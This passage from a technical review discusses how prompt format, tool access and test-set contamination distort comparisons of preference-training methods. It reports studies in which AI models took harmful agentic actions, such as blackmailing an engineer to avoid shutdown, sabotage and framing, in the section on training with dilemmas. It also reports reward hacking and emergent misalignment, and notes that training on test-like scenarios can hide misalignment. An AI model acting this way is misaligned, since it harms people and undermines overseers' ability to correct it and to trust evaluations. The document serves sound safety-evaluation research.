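3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples. It then responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time, whatever the label, and got 40% of new questions right under each label.
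4. They ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on 480 prompts, all with label A. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The names earned nothing.

Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that the model had scored before any of this training. Under label B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always responded as Alice, who refuses under label B. When the researchers ran the last step with label B instead, accuracy rose under label B and fell under label A.

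The paper explains this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy $i$ has weight $w_i$. If $\eta_i$ is the adjustable score that determines this weight, reinforcement learning changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and $\bar{R}$ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice answers 60% of questions correctly under label A. Bob always refuses there, so his reward is 0. With equal weights the mixture averages 0.3, and Alice's score rises at a rate of $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.15$ while Bob's falls at the same rate. Training continues in this direction until Alice has nearly all the weight. Accuracy under label B appears nowhere in the equation.

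The collapse also occurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Accuracy under the unused label fell to zero in every run. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 improved accuracy under both years, but accuracy under 2027 stayed at zero. A further experiment replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, ARC-Easy and the reading-comprehension test RACE-Middle. Training on RACE-Middle raised accuracy on that test from 17% to 34% and lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 37% to 0%. The effect therefore doesn't need artificial labels, although this control changed the subject as well as the format.

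The researchers built this failure into the model. Each of the two policies they taught it refuses under one of the labels, so reinforcement learning could not select a policy that answered under both. The experiment proves that training can improve a model in one format while ruining it in another, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training. It also rewarded correctness rather than preferences and used only one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the results don't suggest that GRPO is more prone to this problem than DPO. They do show that a matched test can miss the problem completely. Someone who tested only under label A would have seen a 23-point improvement and no sign of the failure.

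### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around each message, usually to mark who is speaking. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues ran an early systematic test of its effects in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with one of five templates, then tested each fine-tuned model with all five. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the templates. The Alpaca template comes from an earlier instruction dataset and has no chat markers. The last template adds Meta's recommended safety instructions to the chat markers.

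| Training template | Tested with plain text | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with chat | Tested with chat and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| Plain text | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Alpaca | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 24.0 |
| Chat | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| Chat and safety prompt | 20.9 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 33.5 |

Each model scores between 33% and 34% when tested with the template it was trained with, and between 6% and 32% with a different one. The model trained with the Alpaca template does worse on plain text than it did before training. If one team trained method A with plain text and another trained method B with the Alpaca template, a plain-text test could show a 27-point gap even if both methods had taught the model equally well. A comparison of methods therefore needs to use the same training template for every model, which is easy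 to overlook when the models come from different code libraries.

Matching the template made the models less safe, however. Lyu and colleagues also sent the models 400 harmful requests and measured the share of responses to which GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating. Training and testing with the chat template raised the rate from 2.8% to 11.0%. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, it rose from 0% to 18.1%. But when the safety prompt was present only at test time, the rate was 1.1%, and maths accuracy was only about 3 points lower than with a full match. The researchers recommend this mismatch. It may work because the model learned to comply with requests in the format used for the maths problems, and adding the safety prompt changed that format.

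Lyu and colleagues trained on example answers rather than preferences, as did later studies of the same problem. Several of these studies concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of such training data but changed its form, for example by turning bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice. When asked the same general questions in chat, the models trained on code gave misaligned answers 52.5% less often on average than those trained on advice. The rewriting changed the responses as well as the prompts, so response shift may account for part of this difference.

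Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a test without the training system prompt can miss most of the difference between two training procedures. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for such answers. One version learned from wrong answers written by GPT-4.1 itself, and the other from wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. This kind of training suppressed misalignment on standard questions without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the training prompt, 11.6% of answers to those questions were misaligned in the version trained on GPT-4.1's answers, compared with 21.6% in the version trained on Qwen3-32B's.

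### Rankings before and after prompt optimisation

Rankings of finished models can change with the wording of the instructions too. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ranked five anonymised models from 2024 on eight datasets, first with one shared prompt template for each dataset. They then used software to rewrite the instructions separately for each model and ranked the models again. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is

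$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models in the same order both times and $D$ is the number of pairs that swapped. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The mean over the eight datasets was 0.23, which for five models means that about four of the ten pairs swapped. It ranged from −0.40 on questions for a business consultant to 0.95 on sorting requests into three categories. On GSM8K, a model with only 8 billion parameters took first place after the rewriting.

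These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Tau counts a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a swap between very different ones, and the researchers ran each optimisation only once, so some of the swaps may be chance. The second ranking shows which model does best with a prompt tailored to it, which is useful to a company building a product. A researcher comparing training methods can instead test whether the result depends on wording by giving both models the same several templates.

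### From conversation to tool use

Tool use changes the output as well as the input. A model in a chat can only write text, while an agent (a model that takes actions through software) can send an email or change a record. Safety training often uses conversations, so its effects may not carry over to agents.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning high rewards in training without doing the task properly, and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. They applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts, then tested the models in chat and on agentic tasks, including realistic sessions with Anthropic's coding agent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained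 on the agentic ones. The agentic tasks also differed from the chats in subject, and the study didn't compare preference-training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later added tool definitions to chat-based safety training.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a smaller scale by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless answers to prompts from HH-RLHF. Misaligned answers almost disappeared in plain chat. With a system prompt that asked for answers as Python text, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it but only around 10 answers in 2,400. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data in one training run, with 20% insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4% in plain chat but reached 22.3% with the Python prompt. In this case, chat training carried over to the code format far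 better when it came after the insecure code than when it was mixed in.

The best evidence on tools comes from giving models the same requests in chat and with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five models both as a chat message and as a prompt with tools. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for instance if a call requested protected data. The last column covers only the requests the model had refused in chat. All figures are percentages.

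| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Command R7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |

Qwen refused far more harmful requests than Mistral in chat, but when the models had tools, Qwen made unsafe calls on far more of these requests than Mistral did. Someone who used the chat results to choose between them for an agent would pick the less safe model.

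The columns measure different things, though. A model that rarely calls tools will rarely make an unsafe call. Command R7B used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate on harmful requests partly reflects how rarely it uses tools in general.

The chat prompts didn't mention tools, while the other prompts named specific ones, so Gupta and colleagues can't say how much of the effect comes from the tools themselves rather than the wording. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical and still found substantially more violations when tools were available, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

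The system prompt may also affect how the models rank. With a neutral system prompt in the same experiment, Llama made unsafe calls on 37% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral on 25%. With added safety instructions, Llama's rate dropped to 11% while Mistral's stayed at 23%. Each figure comes from at most 128 requests, so the order of the two models is uncertain under either prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar sensitivity in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Changing the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. Sometimes a model declined the request in its text even though it had attempted the forbidden action.

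Results from chat can also underestimate how well safety training lasts in agents. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used DPO to train models on simulated tool tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness. Based on earlier work on chat, they expected the second round to undo much of the first, but 84% of the safety gains remained. The chat studies also used different data, so format is only one possible reason for the difference.

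None of these studies trained one model with two preference methods and then compared the results both in chat and with tools. That comparison would show directly whether a method's advantage depends on the prompt format.

### A worked check with 200 requests

Suppose a team uses methods A and B to train two copies of the same starting model on the same chat preferences, with the same template. The team then takes 200 harmful requests that are in the same domain as the training prompts but were not used in training, and formats each one both as a chat message and as the same message with tool definitions added. The chat versions are a matched test set, and the tool versions are a transfer test set. In both formats, a response counts as acceptable if the model neither provides the harmful information nor attempts the harmful action.

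Each request gives four results, one for each method in each format. The numbers here are invented:

| Format | A acceptable | B acceptable | Only A acceptable | Only B acceptable | A's lead, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 180 | 168 | 22 | 10 | +6.0 | 2.8 |
| Tools | 136 | 150 | 18 | 32 | −7.0 | 3.5 |

The team should first compare the methods within each format. A is ahead in chat and B is ahead with tools, and each lead is slightly above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining the formats would give B a lead of half a point, so the two methods would look equal.

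The change in A's lead from one format to the other is called the interaction. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 when A's and B's responses to request $i$ are acceptable and 0 otherwise, it is

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(a_i^{\text{tools}} - b_i^{\text{tools}}\big) - \big(a_i^{\text{chat}} - b_i^{\text{chat}}\big)\Big]$$

Here it is $-7 - 6 = -13$ points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 values in the square brackets divided by $\sqrt{200}$. If the differences between the methods in chat are uncorrelated with those in tool use, it is $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.5^2}$, or about 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is about −22 to −4, which is good evidence that the format affects the comparison.

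Calculating the interaction itself is important because comparing two significance tests can mislead. If A's lead with tools had been +2 points, with the same standard error, A's lead would have been significant only in chat. The team might then have concluded that A's advantage is limited to chat. But the interaction would have been only −4 points with a standard error of 4.5, so the two leads might well be the same.

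The team should also run the starting model in both formats. Including harmless requests would show whether a model seems safe only because it avoids using tools. If some of the 200 requests are rewordings of one another, they aren't independent, so the team should treat each group of related requests as one unit when computing the standard error. Gupta and colleagues did this by resampling 128 groups of prompts instead of 384 separate requests.

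With the variation in this example, 200 requests give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is at least about 12.5 points. The same chance of detecting a 6-point interaction would take about 870 requests.

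## Test prompts that are too close to the training prompts

If test prompts repeat the training prompts, or nearly do, a model can score well without having learned anything useful for other prompts. The extreme case is leakage, in which test prompts or near copies of them appear in the training data. But closeness is a matter of degree, and the prompts in a matched test set ought to be fairly close to the training prompts. The table lists the possible relations between test and training prompts, from closest to most distant.

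| Relation to a training prompt | Example | What a high score can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question is in both sets | Training worked and the model fitted its data |
| Paraphrase | The same arithmetic problem in other words | The model doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| Same template | The same kind of dilemma with another company and other names | The model learned to handle that kind of problem |
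| Same source | Prompts that visitors typed into the same website a month later | The model handles what that source usually contains |

### Exact copies

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) explain that they deliberately included every question from TruthfulQA in their dataset to cover truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a popular benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its reference answers helped GPT-4 rate the responses, so the preference labels also carry information about the right answers. The team screened the dataset for overlaps with AlpacaEval and two other test sets and removed 48 samples, but this screen did not cover TruthfulQA.

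A model trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset has trained on the TruthfulQA test prompts, but that doesn't prove that the copied prompts inflated its TruthfulQA score. Ivison and colleagues trained models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, starting from a model that scored 56.6 on truthfulness. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the score slightly, to 55.7. Training on prompts from FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, raised it to 60.8, and training on prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, raised it to 62.4. So training on UltraFeedback can improve a model's TruthfulQA score even without the copied prompts. However, 811 prompts make for a very short training run, and the copies may matter more in a longer one.

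Two methods that train on the same leaked prompts may not benefit equally, because one may fit its training data more closely than the other. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports TruthfulQA gains of 3.9, 5.0 and 16.3 points for three preference-training algorithms applied to UltraFeedback prompts. If those prompts still included the TruthfulQA questions, nobody can tell how much of the 16.3-point gain reflects truthfulness and how much reflects a closer fit to questions seen in training.

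Test prompts also get into training data by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The reinforcement-learning portion contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

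The base model may have been trained on test questions before preference training begins. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of each test set had leaked into four recent base models. For HumanEval, the share ranged from 6.7% in Hy3-preview to 96.3% in ERNIE-5.5-Flash, and for GSM8K, it ranged from 0.8% to 80.1%. If two methods start from the same base model, the leak gives neither an unfair advantage. It is more likely to make the methods harder to tell apart, because if both trained models answer the leaked questions correctly, only the remaining questions can show a difference.

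There is less research on how a leak of test data into the base model's training data interacts with later training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) notes that relatively few studies look at contamination after fine-tuning or alignment.

### Paraphrases

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how far rewording alone can take a model. They had a language model rewrite each question in three benchmarks, kept only rewrites that an overlap check failed to catch, and trained on the results. One GSM8K problem about a woman whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", for example, became a problem about ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and the same answer. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the models with 13 billion parameters:

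| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised the same model's score on the English original, to 80.9%.

This is close to a worst case. The researchers reworded the entire test set, trained on little else, and went through the MMLU questions 16 times. Real datasets contain far fewer paraphrases, mixed with far more other material. But the experiment shows that test questions can leak into training data even when a search finds no copies, and it gives the upper end of how much a missed paraphrase can raise scores.

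Paraphrases also arise by accident, especially when a language model writes the training prompts. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset generated by GPT-3.5. Preference datasets increasingly use synthetic prompts, so they run the same risk.

### Prompts from the same template

Many benchmarks consist of variations on a few patterns. A model trained on half of such a benchmark may get better at the other half, even though it was not trained on those questions or rewordings of them.

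Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It made little difference whether the training problems were exact copies or reworded versions. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the half used for training and 6.5 points on the other.

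They call this *shallow generalisation* when the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark. They estimated that reworded test problems make up about 4 in 10,000 items of real training data. Even at that rate, fine-tuning raised scores by 10 to 11 points on MuSR problems the model hadn't trained on.

The evidence that the gains don't carry over to related benchmarks is weaker. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard for the model could hardly show an improvement. For ZebraLogic, the comparison was with science questions, which aren't closely related to logic puzzles. The team also trained on the items in the existing data that were most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates. Accuracy barely changed, and the team took this as evidence that a shared topic isn't enough. But even the best matches for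 MuSR were not very similar to it, so we can learn little from this result about prompts that do share a topic.

The half that the model didn't train on is a matched test set. A large gain on it reflects real learning and is misleading only when someone presents it as a gain in general reasoning.

### Training on dilemmas that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, gives the clearest example from safety training. It describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions when working as agents in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat conversations without tools. The team concluded that this gap between the training conversations and the agent scenarios was largely responsible, rather than a harmful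 incentive elsewhere in training. One reason was that misalignment fell during further reinforcement learning, when it should have risen if training had been rewarding it.

The test used three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of a competitor's research, and framing someone for a crime. Each was a *honeypot*, a situation that offers the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged across the three kinds. Anthropic finished pretraining the model before it published the scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included copies from that publication.

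The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training on prompts with the same structure as the test's. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of new honeypots, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted. Fine-tuning on these transcripts, which totaled 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%.

They then regenerated the responses with system prompt instructions that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the model explained why the harmful action was wrong instead of just not taking it. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the set to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

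Training on test-like scenarios nearly solved the problem by that measure, but it did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which used different situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

In the alternative dataset, a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The model only replies in conversation, with no tools and no dilemma of its own. Training on three million tokens of this data improved honeypot results as much as training on the 85-million-token set. The resulting model also did better than both honeypot-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment assessment.

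The model trained on honeypots and the model trained on advice got nearly the same honeypot score. The test closely matched the first model's training prompts, but for the second it was a transfer test, because it differed from the advice prompts in who faces the dilemma and in whether the model acts or only talks. The advice-trained model's score of 1% is therefore much better evidence that it will behave well in a third kind of situation, and the broad assessment supports that.

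It would be easy to conclude that more distant training prompts are better, but the responses mattered more than the prompts did:

| Training prompts | Weaker responses | Better-reasoned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots like the test | 15% | about 3%, or about 1% with more data |
| Users asking for advice | 19% | about 1% |

The 19% comes from leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the principles Anthropic sets out for it. Leaving out the step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Distant prompts with poorer responses therefore did no better than test-like prompts with poorer responses. The comparison is rough because the rows use different amounts of data and "weaker" means something slightly different in each.

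Training on material less similar to the test prompts also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A separate experiment moved the training format a little closer to the test. The team took reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, left the request unchanged, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task. With these versions mixed in, performance on the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster during training. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the gain can't be attributed to the tools alone.

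Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they did not compare preference-training methods. Anthropic also assessed its own models with its own scenarios and audits, and the researchers acknowledge that other laboratories may not get the same results. A comparison between two released models is consistent with the findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

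### Prompts from the same source

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured how much a model gains on Arena-Hard, a test whose prompts come from Chatbot Arena users, from training on Chatbot Arena data. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and the rest came from Cohere's fine-tuning data. GPT-4o judged the responses against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

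| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

A rise of 26 points is about nine standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be chance. Changing the source of the data more than doubled the win rate with the same training method. If one team trained method A on Arena conversations and another trained method B on something else, a comparison on Arena-Hard would mostly measure the effect of the data.

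Repeated prompts could account for some of the gain. In January 2025, 7.3% of the previous month's Arena prompts appeared again word for word, and 9% reappeared if near copies are included. But even if exact and near copies made up 9% of Arena-Hard, and each one turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would raise the win rate by only 9 points. Most of the improvement probably came from looser similarity between the training and test prompts.

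The flat MMLU scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a short round of fine-tuning seldom improves knowledge, so a model could get better at answering people's questions in general without scoring higher on it. Chat prompts from another website would have been a better check. The Arena data also differed in its responses as well as its prompts, so the gains may reflect the judge's preference for the style of those responses.

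LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes, and so can't support a claim about scores on Chatbot Arena itself. LMArena is right about the scope. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives its headline figure, a relative gain of up to 112%, for Arena-Hard specifically. But many comparisons of preference-training methods use Arena-Hard, so the concern still applies to them.

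AlpacaEval has a milder overlap of the same kind, in its 129 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An example item in EvalScope's *alpaca eval* documentation is labeled "helpful_base", the name of the basic helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. Dubois and colleagues specify that the 129 prompts came from the *test* split, so a model trained on HH-RLHF's training split has not seen them, but it has seen many from the same source. For such a model, they form a small matched test set inside a benchmark that researchers usually treat as a transfer test. If a team trained on both splits, or on a derived dataset that had merged them, the training data would include the test prompts themselves.

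### How teams screen training data

The usual way to look for leakage is to search for shared sequences of words or tokens, called n-grams. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open model of that name, gives an unusually explicit rule. It compares only the prompts, since developers often regenerate the responses. For a test prompt $x$ with $|x|$ tokens and a training prompt $x'$, the overlap is

$$c(x, x') = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{token } j \text{ of } x \text{ lies in an 8-token sequence that also occurs in } x'\big]$$

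A test prompt counts as overlapping if $c$ exceeds 0.5 for any training prompt. A training set counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any test. The team dropped training sets that overlapped with the tests reserved for final evaluation. When a training set overlapped with a test used during development, the team dropped the whole set if the model performed about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching training prompts.

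The rule can miss a test prompt that differs from a training prompt in only two tokens. If a 20-token test prompt differs from a training prompt only in the tenth token, the matching runs on either side have 9 and 10 tokens, so $c$ is 19/20 and the rule catches the prompt. If the seventh and fourteenth tokens differ instead, the three matching runs have 6 tokens each. These are too short to contain a shared sequence of 8 tokens, so $c$ is zero.

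The 2% limit also allows a little leakage. On AlpacaEval, it permits up to 16 overlapping prompts per training set, which could change a win rate by at most 2 points. A mixture of many training sets could contain more overlapping prompts, because the limit applies to each set separately.

Applied to public datasets, the rule found a great deal:

| Training set | Test | Share of the test that overlaps |
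|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT are logs of real conversations with chatbots, and people probably paste in benchmark questions to test the chatbot. The OpenAssistant figure corresponds to about 147 prompts. AlpacaEval includes 188 prompts from an earlier Open Assistant test set, so most of those probably reappear in the later release.

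A small part of a training set can cover most of a test. The team had to remove only 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca to clean it. The team's version of UltraFeedback kept 41,635 of the original prompts. TruthfulQA is no longer listed as a source, and the team dropped the ShareGPT portion because it was unsure whether users had agreed to its release.

A program can also miss a short match if, to save time, it checks for shared sequences only at every tenth position. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centred model, states that to avoid this the step must be no larger than $\ell - n + 1$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the shortest test passage and $n$ is the number in each sequence. With sequences of 8 tokens, the developers needed a step of 3, and the tool's default of 10 would have put 7.61% of the test entries at risk of being missed.

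A dataset inherits any test prompts in the datasets it is built from, possibly reworded in ways that make them harder to find. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced the sources of post-training datasets and found that some included benchmarks directly. DeepCoder-Preview, for example, contains a version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many reworded duplicates the standard screens catch. They used a language model to find training items in the Olmo 3 data that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general task, and then ran several published screens on the confirmed pairs. The test items came from CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

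| Screen | Duplicates removed, CodeForces | Duplicates removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching 13-grams (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All screens together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The figures may make the screens look worse than they are, because Olmo 3's developers had already screened the data and likely removed the copies that were easiest to find. The figures still show that passing a screen is little evidence that a dataset has no reworded test prompts. *BridgeAlign* (2026), which introduces a preference dataset for the humanities and social sciences, checks for overlap with nine benchmarks using 13-grams and MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short sequences two texts share. It reports an overlap of 0.00% and concludes that the dataset doesn't overlap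 with the benchmarks. That result rules out verbatim copies and close variants but not paraphrases.

N-gram matching can also flag questions that are different. Yang and colleagues give the example of two algebra questions with the same four answer options, "True, True" through "False, True". The options alone are long enough to trigger a match.

Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can in principle catch paraphrases, since two texts that mean the same thing should have similar numbers. *Optimsyn* (2026) adds an embedding search to its 5-gram check. But the similarity threshold is hard to set. If it is too high, the screen misses paraphrases, and if it is too low, the screen removes different questions on the same subject. The Tülu 3 team tried embeddings but dropped them because it couldn't separate paraphrases from prompts that were only similar.

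This problem is especially awkward for a matched test set, because its prompts are meant to resemble the training prompts. A strict enough embedding screen would remove the prompts that make the set matched. Yang and colleagues used embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test prompt, then asked a strong language model whether any of them was the same question. Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar two-step search. Their model recognised at least 96% of the pairs that human reviewers considered equivalent, but for CodeForces it missed 30% of the pairs in which one problem contained the other.

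### When a claim requires removing matched prompts

Tests of some claims should exclude even properly matched prompts. Emergent misalignment is an example, because a model trained to write insecure code has only learned its task if it writes more insecure code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built this requirement into a benchmark called EMERGE. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. The researchers assigned every item to one of 15 subject domains, with GPT-5 proposing labels and people reviewing them. For behaviour $b$ and a model fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the test uses only the items

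$$E_{b,D} = \{x \in E_b \mid \mathrm{dom}(x) \ne \mathrm{dom}(D)\}$$

where $E_b$ is the full set of items for that behaviour and $\mathrm{dom}$ gives the domain. For a model trained on insecure code, for instance, requests for malware drop out of the dangerous-content set.

Suppose 60 of 400 dangerous-content items ask for malware, which is the training domain, and the model misbehaves on 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 16.25%, and about three quarters of the failures come from the malware items. Without those items, the rate is 5%. Two fine-tuning methods could therefore have very different overall rates even if their rates outside the training domain are identical.

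Removing items makes the remaining estimate noisier, so the researchers don't report a behaviour for a dataset if fewer than 100 of its items survive. They test the model on the same surviving items before and after fine-tuning so that a change in prompts isn't mistaken for a change in the model. When a training set directly targets one of the eight behaviours, they report that result separately as a check that the training took effect, and don't count it as evidence of spread.

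For 12 of the 13 training sets, they also fine-tuned a second model on the same prompts with harmless responses. Its misalignment stayed near zero, which suggests that neither the prompts nor fine-tuning on its own caused the first model's misalignment. But the filter only removes test prompts by subject, so those that remain can still share a format with the training prompts. The experiments with system prompts and code templates showed that format alone can bring out misalignment.

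## How to build a test set that matches the training prompts

To compare how well two methods learned a set of preferences, a team needs prompts that neither model has trained on but that match the training prompts in subject and form. This is the reverse of EMERGE's filter. The team can hold out prompts from the training source or write new ones. Many teams instead borrow prompts from real users, which tests something different unless the training prompts came from the same users.

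### The procedure

Suppose a team has 24,000 preference pairs from a chat service that answers questions about income tax, and wants to compare DPO with KTO. The order of the steps matters because some are impossible once training has begun.

1. State the question. The team writes down the claim it hopes to make, such as "DPO learns these annotators' preferences about tax answers better than KTO does". A claim about which model to release would need different prompts.
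2. Define the domain and format. This means recording the share of each subject, the language, the usual length, the number of turns, the chat template and any system prompt or tools. The team should also record how the prompts got into the dataset. Questions that earlier models answered badly are a different collection from a random sample of questions on the same subjects.
3. Group related prompts. All pairs with the same prompt go into one group, together with rewordings, follow-up questions from the same conversation and prompts from the same template. If a few users wrote much of the data, it is safer to group by user.
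4. Split the groups at random before any training. Each group goes whole into the training set, a validation set for tuning, or the test set. The test groups have to stay out of supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training as well as preference training.
5. Remove near copies that remain on both sides, using the screens for leakage. Where possible, the team should delete the copy in the training set. Deleting it from the test set would thin out exactly the questions that users ask most often.
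6. Fix the judge, its criteria and the baseline response. For this question, the criteria should be those the annotators used.
7. Choose the sample size. Under the assumptions used earlier, a good chance of detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 prompts.
8. Add a transfer test set with a named difference. It might contain questions about business tax in the same chat format, or the same income-tax questions with tools available. The judge and the kind of baseline stay the same, so that only the named difference separates the two tests.

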